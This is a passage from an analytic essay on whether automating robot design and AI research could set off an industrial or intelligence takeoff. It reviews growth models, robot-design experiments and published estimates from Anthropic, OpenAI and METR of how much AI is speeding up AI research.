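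Coey also points out that the model cannot represent AI improving itself, because it doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas. He would add "digital workers" as a separate input that companies could multiply by investing in AI. That would speed up growth in the model, but it wouldn't remove the bottlenecks by itself. Digital workers still couldn't do physical jobs such as rewiring a building, so growth would again depend on how quickly robots learned to do them. Coey admits that he hasn't built a model that includes his suggested extensions.

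### Tasks that growth could do without

In Jones and Tonetti's model, every task is essential, so total output would be zero if nobody cared for dementia patients. In reality, a steel mill would obviously keep running. Bayesian Investor argues that people may keep doing some tasks indefinitely, perhaps including dementia care and professional sport, but that industry can expand without them. Karnofsky's reply about automating only mines, factories and energy follows the same logic.

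The reply mostly succeeds for the physical economy, since the remaining tasks limit only what people get out of the extra production. It is much weaker for GDP, which measures what people pay for. People who already have all the manufactured goods they want will spend more on care, teaching and sport. Industrial output could grow a thousandfold while industry's share of the economy shrinks, as farming's share did. Explosive industrial growth could therefore happen alongside modest growth in living standards, and people who disagree about "growth" may sometimes be predicting the same future.

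### Automation that learns from its own data

In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) build a model in which data produced by work eventually remove the bottlenecks. Every task produces data, whether a person or a machine does it. A call centre produces recordings, for example, and a law firm produces case files. The data gradually make machines better at the task, until using a machine is cheaper than employing a person.

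In this model, a low elasticity has the opposite effect to the one it has in Jones and Tonetti's. If one task cannot replace another, the economy has to keep doing the tasks that machines are bad at, so it keeps collecting data on them. When the elasticity is below 1, machines therefore eventually do essentially everything. If tasks are easy to substitute, the economy may instead concentrate on those it already has plenty of data on, and people may keep the rest permanently. Data from one task can also help with another. If a chain of such links connects every task to every other, automation becomes complete in the long run whatever the elasticity.

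How fast this happens depends on whether the economy can build more machines. With a fixed stock of capital, the share of tasks that people do falls as a power law, so it falls more and more slowly. If, for example, the share is inversely proportional to the time elapsed and people still do 10 percent of the tasks after 20 years, they do 5 percent after 40 years and 1 percent only after 200. Wages rise at first and then stagnate.

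When data improve machines at the tasks they already do, let machines take over new tasks, and never lose their value, growth explodes in finite time if people save and build more machines. This happens even if tasks are very hard to substitute for one another, extra data bring steeply diminishing returns, and machines wear out quickly.

The last condition is the most doubtful. Recordings of how technicians ran a chip factory in 2010 are of little use to a company that runs a very different factory today. Some tasks that might hold back growth also produce very little data, because people do them rarely or don't want them recorded. And a proof that growth explodes in finite time doesn't show that it explodes soon. The model gives good reason to doubt that people will keep doing the last tasks forever, but it is consistent with people doing them for another century.

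## What the automation of robot design would show

Software has done parts of a robot designer's job for more than 25 years. The premise of the robot claim is that machines do the whole job, so it matters which parts people still do.

### Robots evolved in a simulator

Researchers began evolving simulated robots in the early 1990s, but those robots existed only in simulation. Lipson and Pollack (2000), in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, connected an evolutionary program to a 3D printer. Their robots consisted of bars, artificial neurons, and linear actuators that made a bar longer or shorter when a neuron fired. The program began with 200 empty designs. It repeatedly picked a design, favouring those that travelled farther, made a random change such as adding a bar or rewiring a neuron, simulated the result, and replaced another design with it. A run lasted 300 to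 600 generations, or about 100,000 simulations. Usually no design moved for the first few dozen generations, because movement requires at least a working neural circuit attached to an actuator.

Successful designs had around 20 parts. Lipson and Pollack printed three of them, which took between 12 and 22 hours each. All three crawled or dragged themselves as they had in simulation, but only one went as far. It covered 38.4 cm, adjusted for the smaller size of the printed robots, compared with a predicted 38.5 cm. The other two managed 22.5 cm instead of 59.6 and 23.4 cm instead of 85.1, because their limbs slipped on the floor in a way the simulator had not allowed for.

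Lipson and Pollack wrote that people only had to snap in the motors and tell the simulation what the printer could make, but people also chose distance as the goal, wrote the simulator, and designed the standard joint and motor mount that every robot used. Nobody had to choose sensors because the robots had none. Lipson and Pollack called the whole system "a primitive replicating robot", though it could not print another printer. They hoped that better simulation and printing might lead to the self-sustaining progress that Moravec had called "escape velocity".

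### A walking robot in 30 seconds

Evolution makes random changes, and most of the resulting designs fail. *Efficient automatic design of robots* (Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that calculates which changes to make. Its simulator computes how a small change to any part of the body would affect the robot's speed, so after each simulation the program adjusts the whole body at once to increase that speed.

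The program started with a soft block, 20 cm by 14 cm, with 64 holes and 64 patches of muscle in random places. The block barely moved. After ten simulations, which took less than 30 seconds on a laptop, it had legs and moved at half a body length per second. Another 99 random starting blocks ended up about as fast. The average speed fell from 0.45 body lengths per second to 0.31 when the program could change only the shape, and to 0.08 when it could change only the muscles.

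Matthews and colleagues built one of the 100 designs. They printed moulds, filled them with silicone, sealed the two halves and connected the robot to an outside air supply, which inflated its muscles twice a second. They coated the robot and the ground in cornstarch to match the friction in the simulator and put rails on either side to keep it straight. The robot moved significantly farther than one with a random design. They acknowledge that the method may not work for metal bodies or rotary motors, and that it improved only the speed of a single behaviour. A useful robot also has to be safe, reliable and cheap to run.

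The result is still quite strong evidence about the robot claim. Matthews and colleagues report that earlier methods needed days on a supercomputer. Their method took half a minute, so by that account it made one part of robot design thousands of times faster. No takeoff followed, and making the robot was then the slow part.

### Language models as designers

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used language models to design robots. In *RoboMoRe* (Fang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes robot bodies and the reward functions that train their controllers, and the resulting robots beat human-engineered designs on eight tasks. *RobotDesignGPT* (2026) turns a user's text and pictures into jointed robot models, which other software can optimise. *Bridging Language and Physics* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model simulator measurements and people's comments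 to design continuum robots, which bend along their whole length like an elephant's trunk.

In the most demanding test so far, *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026), from MIT, gave four AI coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI a stock of about 3,000 brick-compatible parts and some motors. The agents had to design robots to cross ten obstacles, including a wall, a rope and a seesaw, at three levels of difficulty. They had 30 simulations for each task. If they failed, they got 30 more and could design one custom 3D-printable part.

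In simulation, the agents passed 98 percent of the tasks at the easiest level, 70 percent at the next and 48 percent at the hardest. Random search and an evolutionary program passed none with 30 simulations, and at most 20 percent of the easiest tasks with 300 simulations. These two methods mostly built cars and tracked vehicles, while the agents designed cable cars, walkers and "whegs", which are part wheel and part leg. The best agent's first idea passed in more than half its runs, so it seems to have relied mainly on existing engineering knowledge.

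Fifteen designs passed in the original simulator, which used public data about the parts, but none of them crossed its real obstacle in 44 attempts. Tyres slipped, gears came out of mesh and joints pulled apart. One agent then asked for bench tests, which showed, for example, that a pin held less than a fifth of the load the simulator assumed. The agent also compared films of real runs with their simulations and corrected the simulator where they differed. With the new simulator, 66 percent of the designs that passed also crossed the real obstacle. At the two easier levels the figure was 73 percent, and it rose to 93 percent after the agents watched videos of their failures and redesigned the robots.

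These figures are generous because a robot passed if it succeeded once in up to three tries, a standard too low for warehouse work. People built all 135 robots by hand, which took about 240 hours including repairs and testing.

| | Lipson and Pollack | Matthews and colleagues | Nehme and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What software designed | Body and controller | Shape and muscles of a soft body | Body, one custom part and motor program |
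| Simulations for each design | About 100,000 | 10 | Up to 60 |
| Designs built | 3 | 1 | 135 |
| Result in reality | All moved, but two went less than 40% of the predicted distance | Beat a random design | 66% of designs that passed in simulation also worked |
| What people supplied | Goal, building blocks, simulator, motors | Goal, material, simulator, casting, air supply, testing | Goal, parts, building rules, first simulator, assembly, testing |

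None of these robots could sense its surroundings. Even the agents' robots followed a fixed sequence of motor speeds. So none of the three experiments involved choosing sensors or writing software that responds to their readings.

### The rest of an engineer's job

An engineer's work starts before there is a goal to give to software. A hospital might ask for something to move linen at night, and someone has to find out about the lifts, the doors and the budget. Goals also conflict. Liu, Yue and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Physical Recursive Self-Improvement* that the flexible arms a humanoid needs for delicate work can add weight in places that upset its balance. A factory and a security company would therefore want different bodies, and someone has to decide how much balance to give up for dexterity.

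The engineer then has to get the parts. *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design* (2026) uses a language model to help build an engineering model of the problem before other software optimises the design. The components come from fixed catalogues, but suppliers run out of stock, raise prices and stop making things. A simulated robot can also leave out details that a workshop needs to build it. Liu and colleagues note that the standard file formats describe a robot's links and joints but generally omit its wiring, power supply and communications.

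Prototypes, trials and repairs to the design come after that. The language models have made their most impressive progress in finding and fixing failures, though on small robots that people could rebuild in a couple of hours. Commercial robots take much longer. The first version of Unitree's H1 humanoid had four degrees of freedom in each arm, too few for many kinds of handling. Unitree took more than a year to raise the number to seven, according to Liu and colleagues. Better design software would presumably have saved some of that time, but a new body can fail in new ways, which means much of the safety testing has to start again.

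The last job is to design the production line. None of the experiments attempted this, and it may matter most.

### Machines that make the machines

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues in *Toward deep automation* that people picture the wrong kind of automation. Mass production mostly uses simple machines that each make one motion very fast, while people imagine humanoids on a factory floor building more humanoids.

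Suppose making a product takes 1,000 motions. A factory could use 1,000 general-purpose robots, each doing the whole job, or a chain of 1,000 simple devices that each do one motion and pass the product along. If the devices work at the same speed as the robots, both setups make the same amount. But if each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the chain makes 1,000 times as much for the same money.

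Such chains are expensive to design, because each one may need many specialised machines. Drexler expects AI to remove this bottleneck by designing machines that suit the available manufacturing methods. Computer-controlled cutting tools and 3D printers could then make the unusual parts with very little labour. He thinks assembling these one-off machines would be among the hardest tasks to automate and among the least important, because each production line has to be assembled only once and people could keep doing that work.

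The factor of 1,000 is an illustration, and it applies only to products that sell in huge numbers without changing much. A chain of 1,000 devices would not be worth building to make 50 submarines. There is little evidence yet of AI designing production machinery. Drexler cites a BBC report about a Chinese company that makes a chess-playing robot. The company claims that the robotic arm would have raised the price to around $40,000, and that using AI for some of the engineering cut the cost to $1,000.

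If Drexler is right, how much automated robot design would contribute to an industrial explosion depends heavily on which machines count as robots. A program that designed production lines could contribute a great deal, even if nobody ever made a good humanoid, but one that designed excellent walking robots would contribute little while people still had to design the factories.

### Trials that take as long as they take

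*And then we get the robots*, an essay in Inference Magazine, explains why even very capable AI might improve robots slowly. Engineers have to test robots in the real world, where a failure has worse consequences than a wrong answer to a maths problem. Some of the hardware also needs new materials. The essay describes British government-funded projects on artificial muscles and touch-sensitive skins, and notes that simulation is a poor substitute for testing how well a skin survives a month of hard use. It predicts that AI will reduce the number of rounds of building and testing but not eliminate them.

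Much therefore depends on how far simulation can replace trials. In the MIT experiment, a simulator based on published data was wrong about all 15 designs, but some bench tests and a few dozen films improved it enough to predict most results. If other kinds of robots are similar, a few trials could replace many. However, the MIT robots were small, and they either crossed an obstacle or got stuck within minutes. Trials that short can reveal slipping tyres, but not a gear that wears out after 2,000 hours, which is nearly three months of continuous running.

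A reader of the essay replied that people can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in hours, so very capable AI should be able to as well, without years of robotics research. This is a good point about control. Learning this quickly would let AI get much more out of existing robots, but it would not give them stronger hands or longer-lasting gears.

### Whether better robots make a better designer

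Even perfect robot design would establish only the first step of the robot claim. The second step is that the new robots improve the machines that design them. In general they don't, because a better robot improves its designer only if it helps to improve the designer's software or chips.

There are small exceptions. Nehme and colleagues' agent used films of real machines to improve the simulator, which is part of the system that designs the robots. The agents also wrote down lessons after each task and received them at the next level. *When Search Becomes Memory* (2026) describes a program called Auto-Robotist, which goes further by turning its past designs into a library of reusable rules. Rules it learned from designing robots on a 5-by-5 grid helped it design better ones on a 10-by-10 grid. But these are flat, simulated robots, and its developers warn against treating its rules as ready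 for real hardware.

Gains like these run out, as they soon do when an optimising compiler is used to speed itself up. Corrections to the simulator can raise the share of passing designs that work in reality from 66 percent to 100 percent at most. Liu and colleagues hope for a stronger loop, which they call physical recursive self-improvement, where each round of designing bodies and controllers also improves the design process. They list whether this is possible as a long-term open question. They would measure progress by whether experience with past designs reduces the resources needed to find better designs for new problems. This measure would be worth watching, but a program could do well on it without being able to design AI.

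Robots could improve their designer indirectly, by building chip factories. That is the chip-production loop, and its rounds take years.

The third and fourth steps, that the rounds keep getting shorter and that nothing outside the loop slows them down, look weak for the same reasons. Software has cut design time for simple robots from days to seconds, but people still have to cast silicone, wait for parts and test prototypes. So automating robot design would not by itself start a takeoff. If a general AI engineer did the designing, a takeoff might well be close, but the reason would be that the same AI could probably do AI research.

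### From AGI to robots

It may be easier to argue in the other direction, from general AI to robot design. In the fifth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder says he thinks we would probably know which robots to build if we had AGI.

He starts with the jobs that a self-reproducing industrial economy would need. Most are in construction, machinery and other heavy industry, and hardly any are for waiters, teachers or lawyers. He then divides those jobs into tasks and finds that more than half of the work is either unnecessary in such an economy or possible to do remotely. Another 6 percent is operating machines such as cranes, and 8 percent is looking at things and measuring them, which cameras and instruments could mostly take over. The remaining 33 percent needs movement and manual dexterity. Of that 33 percent, about half is in factories, where engineers can arrange everything to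 suit the machines, 32 percent is outdoors, and 18 percent is maintenance and repair, which is hardest because breakdowns are unpredictable and often happen in awkward places.

Binder expects an AGI that could do all remote work to learn to operate most machines as well. People can learn to operate an unfamiliar machine passably within hours and proficiently within months. The AI operating the first robots could report exactly what was going wrong with them and design better ones. Manufacturing enough robots would take several years, during which the designs could improve. If people had to automate everything today, he guesses that they would fail at a few percent of the tasks, especially working by feel in hidden spaces and threading floppy cables.

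The numbers are less reliable than they look, because the 33 percent covers very different tasks and Binder did not assess them individually. For construction, he says he relies on an overall impression. His numbers also depend on counting real-time control of machines as remote work. That is a fair reading of AGI, since some people do operate machines remotely. But a company might claim AGI because its software can do office work, and that software might not be able to run a crane.

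### Brooks on hands

Rodney Brooks, who has built humanoid robots since 1992, is far more pessimistic about hands. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he writes that after decades of work, no human-like robot hand has shown much general dexterity, and that none has led to a design in practical use. He expects the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

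His main reason is touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Companies such as Tesla and Figure are trying to teach robots dexterity from videos of people at work, but video doesn't record force or touch. Brooks accepts that AI learned speech, images and language from enormous amounts of data. But he argues that it relied on methods engineers had already developed for capturing and transmitting those things, and that no comparable methods exist for touch.

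He describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she dropped and fumbled matches and took about four times as long. This is evidence for Brooks, but also for Binder, because she did light the match. A robot that took four times as long as a person but worked 24 hours a day instead of 8 would do three-quarters as much. But the woman could still feel the rest of her hand, and she had learned to use matches when she could feel her fingertips.

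Recent progress favours Binder somewhat. Brooks cites his colleague Benjie Holson's list of 15 household tasks as a challenge for humanoids. One task is to hang up a shirt that has one sleeve inside out. Binder reports that within months the company Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of the tasks, using cameras and simple grippers. Holson has since published a harder list that no robot has completed. Demonstrations are also weak evidence of reliability, and Brooks complained that robots that can do a task in a video often can't do much else.

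Brooks and Binder disagree partly because they are addressing different questions. Brooks argues against the idea that a humanoid robot could take over any manual job without changes to the workplace. Binder would change the workplace, by designing equipment that robots can plug together and replacing broken modules instead of repairing them on the spot. Drexler would also design the machines and the work to suit each other. If this works, the lack of a human-like hand would delay automation much more for old buildings and machinery than for new factories.

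### A test for claims of AGI

If Binder is right, continued failure to automate robot design would be evidence against a company's claim to have built AGI. A robot engineer could do most of the job remotely, from drawing parts to studying videos of failed tests. If an AI couldn't do that work with technicians building its prototypes, it couldn't do essentially all remote work and so wouldn't be AGI.

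Failure to build and test the prototypes without people would be much weaker evidence, because there might not be enough capable robots yet. One revision of a humanoid's arms took over a year, so six months without success would mean little. Five years without success would be hard to explain if companies were trying and could afford to run the AI. Even that would not show that a takeoff was far off, because an AI might be good enough at AI research to start an intelligence explosion while still being very bad at designing gearboxes.

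### Likelihood ratios for two definitions

Whether automated robot design would be a strong sign of a near takeoff depends on how it is defined. On a narrow definition, software receives a goal, a list of parts and a simulator, and designs one kind of robot as well and as cheaply as engineers do. A specialised optimiser could do that. On a broad definition, software handles any commission, from the first conversation with the customer to a working production line, which would require something like a general engineer.

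The likelihood ratio in each row of the table is the first percentage divided by the second. The figures are illustrative, not estimates from data, and again start from a 10 percent chance of a takeoff within ten years.

| Definition | Chance of seeing it if a takeoff is near | Chance of seeing it if not | Likelihood ratio | Chance of takeoff after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 12% |
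| Broad | 30% | 5% | 6 | 40% |

The narrow kind barely changes the estimate, because better simulators and optimisers could produce it whether or not a takeoff was near. The broad kind raises it a lot. The 30 percent is low because a takeoff could begin while people were still designing robots, so not seeing the broad kind lowers the estimate only from 10 percent to about 8.

The 5 percent is the most debatable figure in the table. Someone who expects a chip shortage to hold back AI research for decades might think general engineers could exist for a long time without a takeoff. If that person raised the figure to 15 percent, the likelihood ratio would fall to 2, and seeing the broad kind would raise the chance of a takeoff only to 18 percent.

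## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

Machines now do much more of an AI researcher's job than of a robot engineer's. AI research is also where automation is most likely to lead to further automation, so it is the best available test of whether heavy automation brings acceleration. Anthropic and OpenAI published detailed figures about their own research in 2026, and in November METR published an outside assessment of Anthropic.

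### What the companies count

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that by May 2026 the company's model, Claude, was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's main codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding tool Claude Code. The figure counts only lines in production that Anthropic could trace to Claude. The true share is probably higher, because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines and other software, not people, produced some of the rest. The typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

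In September, Anthropic published an index of AI automation that covers research work beyond writing production code. Favaro and Phillie Wright divided the company's model development work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. By this measure, Claude "led" less than 1 percent of the work in February and 26 percent in August. Leading is level 4 on a five-level scale, and people still supervise at that level. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and, as Tadepalli notes, published neither the list of tasks nor the rating for each one, so outsiders can't check them.

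OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" by September. The company means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It based this judgement on its own measurements. In mid-August, its AI agents (systems that work through long tasks using tools) were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour. (*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* puts the ratio at 5.7.) Until June, the agents had worked fewer hours in total than the people.

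The intern still needs a lot of help. People had to step in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used another AI system to judge which tasks had succeeded, and left out those where the outcome was unclear. OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work and found that very little of it was high-level planning.

These figures measure how much of the work AI does, but a company can hand over much of its work to AI without speeding up its research much. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic probably wouldn't have paid someone to spend four years on it, so the fixes made its product more reliable without adding four years' worth of research.

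### From code to research

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how writing eight times as much code would affect a researcher's total output. If each line is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, all the economic models he used imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled that output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

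Another approach is to ask researchers how much AI helps them. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, by the autumn staff using the company's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR took these figures from informal Slack polls and interviews. Anthropic expected the true gain in March to be somewhat less than fourfold, partly because METR had found that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

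Even if the answers were accurate, AI progress would not speed up by the same factor, because faster researchers still have to share the same chips. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that people would have to work about five times as fast for AI progress to double. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress this way would take roughly ten times the gain it was seeing, which would mean people working about 40 times as fast if the poll was right. Nobody has measured how much faster work speeds up progress. A real 12-fold gain would much more than double the pace of progress by Redwood Research's estimate, but would fall well short of doubling it by Anthropic's.

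As Anthropic's engineers merged more code, human review became a new bottleneck. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025, but the company also had more chips by then, so the increase wasn't all due to AI.

OpenAI also provided some accidental evidence that chips are scarce. In August it restricted its most advanced model, Astra, for security reasons. Within a week, the computing power used for experiments on training Astra-class models had fallen by 59 percent. Experiments on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing power, so researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments ready to run.

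### Goals that people have set

AI does best at research when someone else has chosen the goal and how to score it. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading this as a speed-up in real training, since the result depends on how inefficient the starting code is.

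In a broader test, Anthropic's agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

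Choosing what to do next is harder to score. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had turned out, then compared their answers with what the person did. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 gave the better answer 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview 64 percent. But these moments were picked because the person had chosen badly. At 127 moments when the person had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time.

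Favaro and Clark reply that AI rarely advances through brilliant choices. They argue that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude is now very good at this. If they are right, people who only set directions could each steer far more research than before. This would speed up progress as long as there were good directions to choose and chips to try them on.

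### Whether the pace has doubled

Anthropic's safety policy contains the clearest statement of how fast progress would have to be, in its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold has two parts. Anthropic must see or expect its models improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI automating the research, rather than from more chips or other inputs.

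When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it reported in the model's system card, which describes its safety tests, that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration of research due to AI. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card gave an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times. This is compatible with Claude writing more than 80 percent of the code. If writing code took half of a researcher's time, for example, doing it eight times as fast would make the whole job only about 1.8 times as fast.

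*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a true figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

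For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's researchers spent 11 weeks reviewing the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 staff. They judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

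Their main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into a single score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends heavily on models that only Anthropic can use. Adding the newest internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that three of the models METR examined were better than any the public had seen. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate.

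The estimated speedup also depends on how METR analyses the scores. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that different methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. That might mean Anthropic has sped up more than the rest of the field. But outsiders do not usually see other companies' unreleased models, so the comparison may be unfair to those companies.

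| Estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card, September, as thezvi reports it | at least 1.5 |
| METR's calculation from the private August risk report | 1.97 |
| METR's estimate from Anthropic's index of test scores, October | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under different methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Scores with other companies' models included | 1.4 |
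| METR's overall judgement, October | about 2 (1.3 to 3) |

Together, the estimates make a real acceleration likely and a doubling quite plausible, though not established. They all concern tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work could be slower.

### Whether AI is the reason

A faster pace would support the feedback argument only if AI caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez adds that a burst of hiring, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it has lasted. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

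Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic could redact anything it had not already published. METR says that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

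METR has some independence from AI companies. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Its conclusion also differed from what its staff had predicted. According to thezvi, they had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they simply found what they were looking for.

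If AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. Anyone who requires AI alone to have doubled the pace can therefore still say, as Anthropic did in September, that it has not. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, requires only that the pace has doubled and that AI is plausibly the reason, and she concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company had crossed it by mid-July. Anthropic has told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The disagreement is over a small difference, and the more important fact is that the pace seems to be near double.

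Machines took over nearly all farm work, but overall economic growth did not take off. In AI research, by contrast, partial automation has probably sped up the field that produces the machines. The speed-up is still much smaller than the growth in code or in the hours that agents work, and it comes from people using AI as an assistant. Staff told METR that AI working entirely by itself contributes much less, though METR saw some signs that this would soon change.

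### One bend or a curve

A doubled pace of progress would amount to a takeoff only if the pace kept rising. Rodriguez describes Anthropic's test scores as rising about twice as fast from around October 2025, but a one-off improvement would also produce a single speedup like that. If coding agents had made every researcher twice as effective and then stopped improving, Anthropic would keep progressing at twice its old rate indefinitely. Compounding gains would instead raise the pace again, to perhaps four times the old rate in the next year and eight times in the year after.

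Cotra says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The data cover only about a year since the bend, which is too short to show whether it will compound. The gain reported in staff polls doubled within months, which suggests that AI's help is still growing, but such polls are the weakest evidence available. METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or chips that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

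*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published by Cunningham and colleagues in September, estimated how strongly improvements in AI feed back into further improvements. It concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but was getting stronger. This is consistent with what METR found a few weeks later, because AI can double the pace of research even if the feedback is too weak to keep accelerating it without more chips and people.

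### What task lengths imply

Tadepalli uses METR's tests to infer how fast AI is taking over research, and the estimate of the returns for capability depends on that speed. In these tests, the best models' time horizon, the length of task they complete half the time, has doubled every 131 days since 2023.

Tadepalli converts this into a share of research by assuming that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. The share left for people then depends on how much research time goes into long tasks. Judging by the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that people still do. At the recent rate of doubling, people's share would shrink by 72 percent in six months.

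Anthropic's ratings of its own research work show a much slower change than METR's tests do. The share of work that Claude did not lead fell by about a quarter, from just over 99 percent in February to 74 percent in August. METR's tests may exaggerate the speed of automation, because their tasks have clear answers and a model needs to succeed only half the time.

If people's share of the work shrank only as fast as those ratings suggest, and everything else in the calculation stayed the same, the returns for capability would fall from 3.45 to about 0.8, below the 1 required for an explosion. Six months of one company's ratings are not enough to establish this lower figure. They also cover only the beginning of the process, because Claude's share started near zero, and later tasks might go faster or slower. Still, the ratings make the capability condition look much less likely to hold.

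The other condition, on efficiency, was already in doubt. Tadepalli's central estimate is that AI gets about 2.5 times as much done each year with the same computing power. Research staff at the leading companies have been growing about 2.4-fold a year, so efficiency is growing only slightly faster than research effort, and the returns to that effort are barely above 1. One of the four studies behind the estimate implies a 3.2-fold gain each year, while another implies only about 9 percent because it leaves out improvements that grow with model size.

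The calculation could also be too pessimistic. It treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as only more efficient at that task, so it leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement. Anthropic's tests suggest that its models do not yet have such judgement, since they rarely improve on a researcher's good decisions.

The companies have better figures for efficiency. Anthropic showed METR its records of how efficiently its models run and how this has changed. McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish in the coming weeks its own analysis of how fast it is progressing, including where it stands against its threshold.

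## Whether economic statistics would show a takeoff approaching

AI companies keep much of the evidence about their own progress private, but anyone can look up national statistics. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, has used them to test whether the whole economy is approaching a singularity. He set out a growth model and six main tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2015), replaced two of the tests in a later version (Nordhaus 2017), and published the paper in an economics journal (Nordhaus 2021). He concluded each time that the singularity was not near.

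### Computers that make more computers

The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014. Nordhaus points out that this need not have much effect on the economy as a whole, because people still need goods such as food, which take labour, energy and raw materials as well as information to produce. The effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily information can replace those other inputs.

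His model has two inputs. K is the stock of information capital, such as computers and software. L stands for labour and everything else that grows slowly. A is how productive each unit of information capital is, and it improves at a constant rate h. People invest a share s of output Y in more capital, and a fraction δ of the capital wears out each year. Output then grows at the rate

g = α · (h + s · Y/K − δ) + (1 − α) · n

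Here n is the growth rate of L, and α is how strongly output responds to extra capital. In a competitive economy, α is also capital's share of income.

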